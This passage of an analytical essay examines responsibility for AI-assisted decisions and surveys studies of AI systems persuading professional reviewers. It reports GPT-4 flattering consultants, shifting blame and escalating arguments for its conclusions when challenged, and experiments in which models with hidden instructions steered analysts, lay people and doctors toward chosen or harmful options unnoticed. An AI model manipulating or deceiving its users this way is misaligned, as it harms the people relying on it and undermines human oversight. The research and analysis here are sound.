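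Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. In their example, an army could fail this test if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In their view, this is arguably a responsibility gap.

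The original maternity case looks similar. The developer's engineers knew that the drive times assumed empty roads, and presumably expected planners to check them. The analyst knew that her signature mattered but didn't know about the assumption. One printed sentence stating the assumption would have prevented the result, and the engineers could have foreseen that someone would need it, so it would be strange to say that nobody was at fault. The two conditions are more useful for designing a review than for assigning blame once it has failed.

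### Whether there is a gap to fill

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) explains the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace the harm to a person, we can hold that person responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand a culprit, just as it would be if lightning had hit a barn.

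Tigard also thinks our practices can cope with unpredictable machines, because we already hold people accountable for unpredictable dogs. We can direct some demands at designers, programmers or users, and others at making the technology behave better in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that debugging a system after it fails does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe ones.

Tigard seems right that if everyone acted reasonably, looking for a culprit would be unjust. But the comparison with lightning doesn't quite hold, because people buy AI systems to save staff time. A mother who gave birth at the roadside also has demands other than blame. The manuscript *Responsibility Gaps* points out that such gaps can make it hard to obtain compensation, an apology or even an explanation. In a later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), Tigard accepts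 that there are often good reasons not to let people off, even when nobody deserves punishment.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to shrug this off as bad luck. The child's parents can demand an explanation, and he owes them one. Kiener concludes that anyone who contributes to a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. They may be blamed if their answers reveal a fault.

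The analyst, her managers and the developer would all owe the mother an explanation even in the honest one-sided case, because owing one doesn't require being at fault. Kiener concedes that there may be too many people to question them all, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary.

One way around this problem is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) suggests that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. The hospital's board chair could promise before the vote to answer publicly for the effects of the closure. The volunteer should not be the analyst,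 because that would create another moral crumple zone.

The chair would also have to face the people affected. Vallor and Vierkant think the deeper problem with AI is that the people behind a system are rarely vulnerable to those it harms. They think holding one another responsible works partly because each side can be moved by the other. A chair who has to meet the families in person is more exposed than one who signs a press release.

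### Compensation without blame

An injured mother may need money whether or not anyone was at fault. Matthias notes that society already uses insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Another option is strict liability for defective products, as in the EU's product liability directive, though a court might not consider an argument defective if it was true but incomplete.

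A compensation fund could avoid that problem. Virginia and Florida have run such funds since the late 1980s for certain serious brain injuries at birth. Charges on doctors and hospitals provide most of the money. Families don't have to prove negligence, but they generally give up the right to sue. A similar fund for AI-assisted decisions might be cheap. If one report in 4,000 led to a £1 million injury that was nobody's fault, a charge of £250 per report would cover the payments, though not the cost of running the fund.

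A flat charge would give developers and deployers no reason to reduce injuries. The fund could charge more to those whose systems led to more claims, as motor insurers do with drivers. It would also need the right to recover money from anyone who turned out to be at fault, or careless organisations could leave it to pay for the harm they caused. The mother could still be paid without learning why the unit closed. Vallor and Vierkant similarly argue that for some grave harms, a corporate fine would not satisfy victims unless someone in particular was also morally blamed.

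### The maternity unit with and without a culprit

The original closure doesn't leave a responsibility gap. The analyst, her managers and the developer could each have taken a simple precaution without predicting the system's replies. Each had only part of the control and part of the knowledge, so the blame is hard to divide, but they are still to blame.

Perhaps no one could fairly be blamed for the closure in which women set out too late, provided that the analyst, her managers and the developer had all taken the precautions described. In that case, nobody should lose a job or a licence over it. The chair would still owe the families an explanation, and a fund could compensate them for the injuries. The hospital group and the developer would also have to find out why the system had missed the two local reports and whether it often leaves out evidence against its own recommendations. If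 they didn't, and the system persuaded another analyst in the same way a year later, they could no longer say that nobody could have known about the problem.

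## Whether experts are persuaded by the systems they review

The hospital analyst is a made-up example, and real professionals may not give up sound objections as she did. Most experiments on persuasive AI have used members of the public, who had no professional duty to check anything. A few recent studies have instead tested consultants, data analysts and doctors using a chatbot or an agent. They leave little doubt that an AI system can change what professionals decide. They show less clearly how often the system's arguments cause the change, and how often professionals just go along with a tool that is usually right.

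### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues coined the term "persuasion bombing" for how GPT-4 responded when management consultants questioned it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, they studied staff at Boston Consulting Group who used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. They followed 72 consultants who tried to validate its answers, for instance by asking it to justify a figure or pointing out an inconsistency.

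GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. When the consultant first challenged its conclusion, the model added statistics and other material to support it. If he pressed further, the model apologised, flattered him and assured him of its effort and openness, but kept the conclusion. If he still wasn't satisfied, it used a wider mix of approaches, until the exchange read like a sales pitch.

The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. To seem credible, GPT-4 laid out its calculations, apologised for errors while treating them as minor, or shifted the blame, telling one consultant that he didn't seem to have provided any financial data. To appeal to logic, it used comparisons and precise-looking figures. To appeal to emotion, it echoed the consultant's words, told him he was right, and used "we" as if they were partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating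 LLM Output*, a summary of the researchers' article, adds that the volume of unrequested data could lead consultants to override their own judgement.

Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you* adds that they made 132 attempts at validation. The figures are consistent if 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it, a little under twice each on average. If so, about 70% never challenged it, which may be a bigger problem for human review than GPT-4's replies to those who did.

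The transcripts record what GPT-4 wrote, but not how it affected the consultants' decisions. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group who raised the same objections and got neutral replies, and none of these accounts mentions one. Randazzo told Walsh that a person may be persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. The difference matters for blame because someone who gives in from exhaustion still doubts the output when she signs off on it.

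Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, has other objections. He finds the rhetorical theory dated, along with the AI model, GPT-4, which came out in 2023. He isn't sure the business case has a correct answer, and says a student might also defend her approach against a professor's judgement. He thinks a model asked to validate its answer does what people do when asked to validate theirs.

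His best point is that GPT-4's recommendation may have been correct. Whether a page of supporting statistics is a reasonable reply to "can you justify this?" or an evasion depends on whether the recommendation is sound. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pressed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but the choice of a clothing brand to invest in leaves a lot of room for argument. The model's age is also a problem, because newer models may argue better or may give in more easily, as the people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's sycophancy would expect.

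Skills4Good AI also reports that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 attempts. A result without exceptions is surprising, and it may depend on how broadly the researchers defined escalation.

A convincing reply doesn't necessarily change a decision, either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. A researcher who had read only the chats could easily have concluded that the chatbots were persuading people. Consultants might behave differently, because a donation depends more on a person's values than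 a business analysis does.

When reviewers asked GPT-4 to check its own answer, it tended to produce more argument for that answer, so a reviewer who relied on this alone had no independent check. The lawyer in *Mata* had much the same experience. Hila Lifshitz, one of Randazzo's co-authors, went further than this evidence supports when she told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

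### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who’s Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial at Anthropic that did measure decisions. The researchers gave 50 professional analysts a task to do with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The analysts all practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what caused what. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that an agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

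The analysts' imaginary client was Greenfields, a farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service improved productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. The data came from farms that had chosen whether to join, so simply comparing those that joined with those that didn't could mislead.

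Each analyst faced four decisions about method before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare the farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- whether to cover all the members or only the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more

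A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For every analyst and every decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify anything, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been assigned an option to favour.

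On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. When the agent agreed, analysts switched in only about 7% of cases.

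The agent's lean had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). A gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the lean had no effect. With 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size, so it doesn't show that the final decision was safe from influence.

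The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. An analyst's choices of method affect her estimate, and the estimate largely determines whether the service passes the board's test. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans on method alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, or for about ten fewer people. The analysis was exploratory, and the four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each. But the explanation is plausible, because influencing how success is measured can change a board's decision without any argument about the decision itself.

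The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 analysts had started, KIberblick reports. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, so registering late provides less protection. The late registration can't explain the main finding, though. Even if the first 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would have had to follow it about 79% of the time to bring the average to 86%. A borderline result, like the one for the final recommendation, deserves more caution.

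KIberblick also lists limits that the researchers acknowledge. They used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. Ordinary agents, unlike those in the study, also don't get secret instructions to favour one side. They still have preferences, though. In a separate test, an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

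The agent seems to have made the work better in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. These figures are hard to interpret because IT之家 doesn't explain how the researchers formed the group without AI. The coin flips assigned leans only among people who had an agent, so they don't make this comparison fair. If the people working alone were less experienced or less motivated, some of the gap had nothing to do with AI. Still, a difference this large suggests the analysts had good reason to value the agent's help.

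### How many choices depended on the agent

Coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so the trial can be used to estimate how many choices would have gone the other way if the agent had favoured the other option. For example, analysts chose between yield per hectare and yield relative to costs. If the average result applies equally to both options, 86% of analysts chose yield per hectare when the agent favoured it, and 14% did when the agent favoured yield relative to costs.

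Let *f* be the share of analysts who would go with whichever option the agent favoured. Let *a* be the share who would choose hectares regardless, and *d* the share who would always do the opposite of what the agent wanted. The people who choose hectares when the agent favours it are *a* and *f*, and those who choose it when the agent opposes it are *a* and *d*. So

$$a + f = 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a + d = 0.14$$

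Subtracting one from the other gives *f* = 0.72 + *d*. Since *d* can't be negative, at least 72% of the analysts would have gone whichever way the agent leaned. As a share of the 86% who did choose the favoured option, that is at least

$$\frac{0.86 - 0.14}{0.86} \approx 0.84$$

At least 84% of the choices that matched the agent's lean therefore depended on that lean. If some analysts chose the opposite option in reaction to the agent's lean, the true share is higher.

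The 84% figure is an average, and individual analysts may be far from it. An analyst who has measured yield per hectare for twenty years, and wrote it into her plan before she opened the agent, probably belongs to the 16% who would have chosen it anyway, while one who began by asking the agent what to measure probably doesn't. A lawyer might still cite the figure in a civil court, because these courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not a cause of the harm, and 84% is well over half. The average is a reasonable starting point if investigators know nothing else about the analyst, but they usually know much more.

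The calculation also compares the agent with one that argued for the opposite option. A court might prefer to ask what the analyst would have done with a neutral adviser, and that changes the answer a lot. Suppose half the analysts would have chosen hectares if the agent had presented both options evenly. Since 86% chose hectares when the agent favoured them, its lean led at least 36% of all analysts to that choice, or 42% of those who made it. The lean accounted for at most 50% of all analysts, because only half would have chosen otherwise, and that is 58% of those who chose hectares. The range from 42% to 58% includes 50%, so the trial could not establish whether the lean was more likely than not the reason for a particular choice.

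The 84% figure also does not apply to the hospital case. The Greenfields analysts were choosing between two defensible methods, often with no prior preference, while the hospital analyst had local knowledge about a fact. She would be wrong to tell an inquiry that there was an 84% chance the system had caused her to sign.

### Advisers told to give bad advice

Both options at Greenfields were defensible, so nobody there made a mistake by following the agent. An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an adviser favours a worse option. They first described the experiment in a preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), and published the final version in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026.

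The researchers recruited 233 members of the public and gave each one three scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had four options. The researchers designed one to be best for the person described and three to be worse, such as a product that locked the buyer into a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

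All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality profile. One was supposed to help the participant. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular bad option, which gave it 100 points for success, 50 if the participant preferred a different bad option, and nothing if the participant preferred the best one. A third had the same instructions plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

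The advisers with hidden goals raised the odds that participants preferred the bad option by roughly five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of people would have preferred the bad option after talking to the helpful adviser, a fivefold increase in the odds would bring that to about 56%, and an eightfold increase to 67%. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

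Adding the list of tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective, which fits what Akbulut and colleagues found about manipulative cues. The adviser's hidden goal seems to matter more than the tactics it uses.

The participants considered somebody else's invented problem, with no money at stake and no professional training to draw on. Some noticed, without being asked, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. According to the preprint, people's ratings also moved somewhat in the wrong direction even after they talked to the helpful adviser. The experiment is good evidence that an adviser's hidden goal can change a lay person's stated preferences, but it didn't test whether an expert would have caught the bad advice.

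Barrit, Salvagno, Corriero and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested whether conversational AI could sway the judgment of 225 doctors from 42 countries. The doctors all worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain injury or illness, and made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases from that field. Each doctor used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one that had it steer them towards correct options and one that had it steer them towards harmful ones. The doctors did not know about the instructions. A group of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

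The share of the doctors' decisions that were harmful was 2% with the helpful instructions and 49% with the adversarial ones, while the share that were correct fell from 83% to 25%. Out of 225 doctors, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, compared with 21 with the helpful one. The same calculation as before suggests that at least 96% of the harmful decisions made with the adversarial model depended on its instructions, though the comparison is again with a helpful adviser rather than with no adviser.

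This is the strongest evidence that experts can be led into error within their own field. The test is extreme, because a hospital that bought such a system would be the victim of something close to sabotage, and whoever wrote the instructions would deserve most of the blame. An ordinary system does not try to hide its mistakes. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a doctor will notice when a system argues well for a harmful treatment, whatever the cause of its mistake.

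Experience offered no clear protection in this experiment. At Greenfields, IT之家 reports, the analysts' experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference either, though a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest effect. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports a more encouraging result from 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work.

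These results may not conflict. An expert can recognise invalid code because it breaks rules she knows, but she has no such rule to apply when an agent recommends one of two defensible methods. The doctors' results are harder to explain this way because their cases had agreed answers, although the model had been instructed to lead them away from those answers.

### What reviewers leave out of their own accounts

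When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices after the Greenfields task, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position. Analysts who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

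The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and they weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, or themselves. An analyst who is asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for that choice without saying who suggested it, just as a doctor explaining a prescription doesn't usually mention the colleague who recommended the drug.

Fifty-two percent of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent's direct effect was smallest on this decision, so many of them may have reasoned quite independently from their estimate to their recommendation. But they may not have realised how much the agent had influenced the estimate.

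The doctors' reports are harder to excuse in this way. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two doctors suspected systematic steering or manipulation. In the *PNAS* experiment, 76% to 87% of participants described the advisers with hidden goals as helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of scenario. For the helpful adviser, the share was 97.5% in the financial scenarios and 87.2% in the emotional ones. A hospital that surveyed its staff about such a system might well find most of them satisfied.

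People overlooked outside influences on their judgement long before they used AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price affected their valuations as much as it affected those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

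This makes it harder to hold a reviewer accountable, because an inquiry depends partly on her own explanation of what she did. The hospital analyst might sincerely tell an inquiry that she accepted the closure because larger units get better results and the staffing data were convincing. The inquiry would see where her reasons came from only if it also had the conversation. Without it, the inquiry might conclude that she had weighed the evidence independently and got it wrong, and blame her more than she deserves.

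A reviewer may also wrongly say that the system persuaded her, and she has an obvious reason to do so once an ambulance has arrived too late. If people are poor judges of what influenced them, her claim is no more reliable than another reviewer's claim to have decided alone. Turner similarly argues that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the output would be better evidence than either claim.

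### Persuasion or sensible deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues write that the analysts let the agent's leans settle most of the analysis "whether they were persuaded or went along," which leaves open whether the agent persuaded them. Going along can be sensible. The Greenfields analysts had a capable assistant and about an hour to analyze an industry they didn't know. If both ways of measuring productivity were defensible, arguing about which to use may have seemed a poor use of that hour.

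Details of the trial suggest that much of the agreement was of this kind. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the agent had no stated doubt to overcome. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first figure or suggestion in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

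When the agent argued against an opinion that analysts already held, 60% of them gave it up. Those who switched sides look more like the hospital analyst, but there can't have been many such cases, since the agent usually spoke first. Switching may also have been reasonable, because the agent could have made a good argument the analyst hadn't considered.

A bit of arithmetic shows how far sensible deference alone can go. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the agent is right 90% of the time and the analyst 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong. The probability that the agent is the one who is right is

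$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.30}{0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.70} \approx 0.79$$

An analyst who knew these figures should usually defer to the agent, even if it offered no argument. But if the question is about the one road she drives every week, on which she is right 95% of the time, the probability that the agent is right when they disagree falls to about 32%, so she should keep her objection. How much a reviewer should defer depends on the question, and one who defers equally often on every topic is probably not weighing her own knowledge against the system's.

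Even when deference makes sense for each analyst, it can mislead the people who rely on them. Suppose the Greenfields board asked two analysts for separate opinions, and both used an agent with the same lean. If each followed it 86% of the time, and they were otherwise independent, they would agree on a given choice of method

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

or 76% of the time. Two analysts choosing at random would agree half the time. The board might take the extra agreement as confirmation, although much of it came from one agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus among teams that use the same model.

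### An experiment that would separate them

To tell persuasion from sensible deference, researchers would have to vary the system's arguments separately from its recommendations. They could give professional reviewers cases with known answers and have them record their own answer to each before seeing the system's. The system's recommendations would be right in most cases, and the reviewers would know roughly how often. They should also be able to consult an outside source, as they could at work.

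Researchers would then randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One would see only the recommendation, another would also get a written explanation, and the third could question the system. Any agreement in the first group would reflect deference, since those reviewers saw no arguments. Any extra agreement in the third group would come from the conversation.

The extra agreement could mean that the conversation helped reviewers, in which case they would accept more of the right recommendations without accepting many more of the wrong ones. If acceptance of both rose by about the same amount, the reviewers would be responding to the system's arguments without getting any better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

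The results could also look good overall even if reviewers caught fewer of the system's errors. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right. Reviewers who see only the recommendation accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, while those who can question the system about it accept 90% and 70%.

| | Recommendation only | With conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 | 810 |
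| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions in total | 770 | 840 |

The conversation leads to 70 more correct decisions, so a manager looking at the total would probably be pleased, but the reviewers now catch only 30 of the system's 100 mistakes instead of 50. The conversation prevents 90 wrongful rejections and lets through 20 more errors, so it does harm overall if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than four and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. In a maternity unit, the difference could easily be that large.

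Barrit and colleagues came close to this design, using real experts, cases with agreed answers, and a model that gave good or bad advice to the same doctors. They could have learned more about persuasion by adding a group of doctors who saw the harmful recommendations with no conversation. The main problem would have been trust in the system if those doctors had made nearly as many harmful decisions, and the model's arguments if they had made far fewer.

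The experiment would also have to use systems as organisations deploy them. Randazzo and colleagues studied an ordinary model without hidden instructions, but didn't measure whether its replies changed anyone's mind. In the other trials, researchers measured this but told the model which side to take. A hospital group deciding how far to trust its analysts' signatures needs to know what happens when a system that hasn't been told which side to take makes a mistake and the analyst points it out.

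## Whether reviewers can resist, and what helps them

A reviewer who accepts a bad recommendation is at fault only if a careful reviewer in her position would probably have rejected it, which is partly a question of fact. The analyst who signed should have to explain why she didn't catch the problem with the hospital system's drive time if nine in ten careful planners would have. But if nine in ten would also have signed, blaming her achieves little, and an inquiry should ask why the hospital group relied on a check that nearly everyone fails.

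Careful people fail such checks more often than their employers might expect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Since even the very experienced readers were then wrong more often than not, it would be hard to call any one reader negligent for making the same mistake.

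An employer can test its reviewers by placing known errors among the AI outputs they check and counting how many they catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this seeded-error test to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard.

Counting caught errors isn't enough, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice, from a bare recommendation to one with explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The fullest version raised the share of sensible decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only by changing how often people followed the advice. They got no better at telling good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. A remedy for persuasion should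 help reviewers keep their sound objections without making them cling to mistaken ones.

### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

If blame makes people careful, telling a reviewer she will have to answer for a decision should help her resist. Psychologists began testing this idea in the 1990s, mostly with simulated aircraft. They studied commission errors, in which someone follows an automated instruction even though better information contradicts it.

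Early studies suggested that accountability helps. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated battle, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

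Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in a simulated modern cockpit. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance, but the pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful people may feel more responsible. Either way, professionals who already expect to answer to a licensing body may gain little from another reminder of their accountability.

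What trainers tell people about automation also seems to matter. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right, yet on average they followed 3.25 of the six. A second crew member made no difference, and neither did the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

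Only one version of the training made a difference. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the wrong ones on average. Those who were told they must check followed 3.31, too small a change to rule out chance. A third group, who also learned about the specific errors people make with automation, followed 2.59. This gives some support to the advice, reported by Walsh from the researchers who studied the consultants, that companies should train staff to recognise an AI's persuasive tactics. But even the third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the aid had not tried to persuade them.

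The effect of accountability may depend on what the person has to answer for. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain to an informed audience, whose views they don't know, how they reached a judgement. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* asks whether examining someone's process produces more accurate judgements than looking only at the outcome, and the evidence is mixed. In a ten-month forecasting tournament reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang and colleagues, 2017), forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their methods.

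But forecasters in a tournament soon learn whether they were right. A planner who recommends closing a maternity unit may wait years to find out, and if she recommends keeping it open, she may never know. Holding her accountable for how she reached her recommendation, rather than for whether it proved right, therefore seems to suit her work better, though the forecasting result is a reason to doubt that it would make her more accurate.

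Wilkins points out in a university thesis that most research on accountability has looked at how people deal with other people rather than with automation. The aids in these experiments also couldn't argue. An accountable reviewer has to give reasons, and a conversational system makes that easy because she can borrow its reasons, as most of the Greenfields analysts did.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

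Another common remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it should stop the AI's suggestion from becoming the starting point for their thinking. It seemed to help in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which members of the Spanish public judged defendants with help from an AI that gave wrong assessments. They were more accurate when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment.

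The best test with doctors found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, randomly divided 48 physicians into two groups. Each physician classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the fourth. In the last block, the sound and its on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign of a malfunction.

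One group saw the AI's one-word answer before each recording. The other group listened first, gave an answer, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first.

That gap is about one and a quarter recordings out of ten. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but scores within each group varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the last block about 9% of the time. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that forming a view first helps, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

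The physicians' unassisted first answers were about as accurate in every block, but their accuracy with the AI's help fell below that level as the AI got worse. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so a physician who switched to its answer always gave up a correct one. Those who switched were in much the same position as the hospital analyst, except that a single word, with no argument, was enough to change their answers.

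The physicians weren't necessarily careless. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own. If the AI is 96% accurate and their mistakes are independent, it will be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. Her mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure. If it were correct, she would disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten, but in the last block she would have disagreed on about eight. Yet only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The physicians had also grown less confident in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, although those answers were as good as ever.

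A computer could easily count those disagreements if reviewers recorded their own answers first. That may be a better reason to use the technique than any effect on accuracy. The record would help a hospital notice a failing system and serve as evidence in a later inquiry. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect such malfunctions.

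The trial has clear limits. Final-year medical students made up 38% of the sample, and only 23% were experienced physicians. Participants had none of the other information a doctor would have about a patient, and the AI failed faster than most real systems would. With 24 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. But an organisation that tells reviewers to write down an answer first can't assume they will stick to it.

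### Arguments for both answers

The analyst heard only the case for closing the unit. Showing her the case against it might have helped her hold on to her doubt. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 192 online participants. Each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed an answer to each question, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

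People who read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. They also moved less towards its answer, with the odds they gave it rising about threefold on average over the exercise, compared with fivefold in the other group.

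The drawback of that caution was that people who trusted the model less gave worse probabilities overall, because it was right three times out of four. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar trade-off when an AI played devil's advocate. People accepted less bad advice than they did from an AI that simply recommended an answer, but they also rejected more good advice. An AI that only analysed the evidence reduced both mistakes when the AI itself performed poorly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that presenting a case for and against a claim may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

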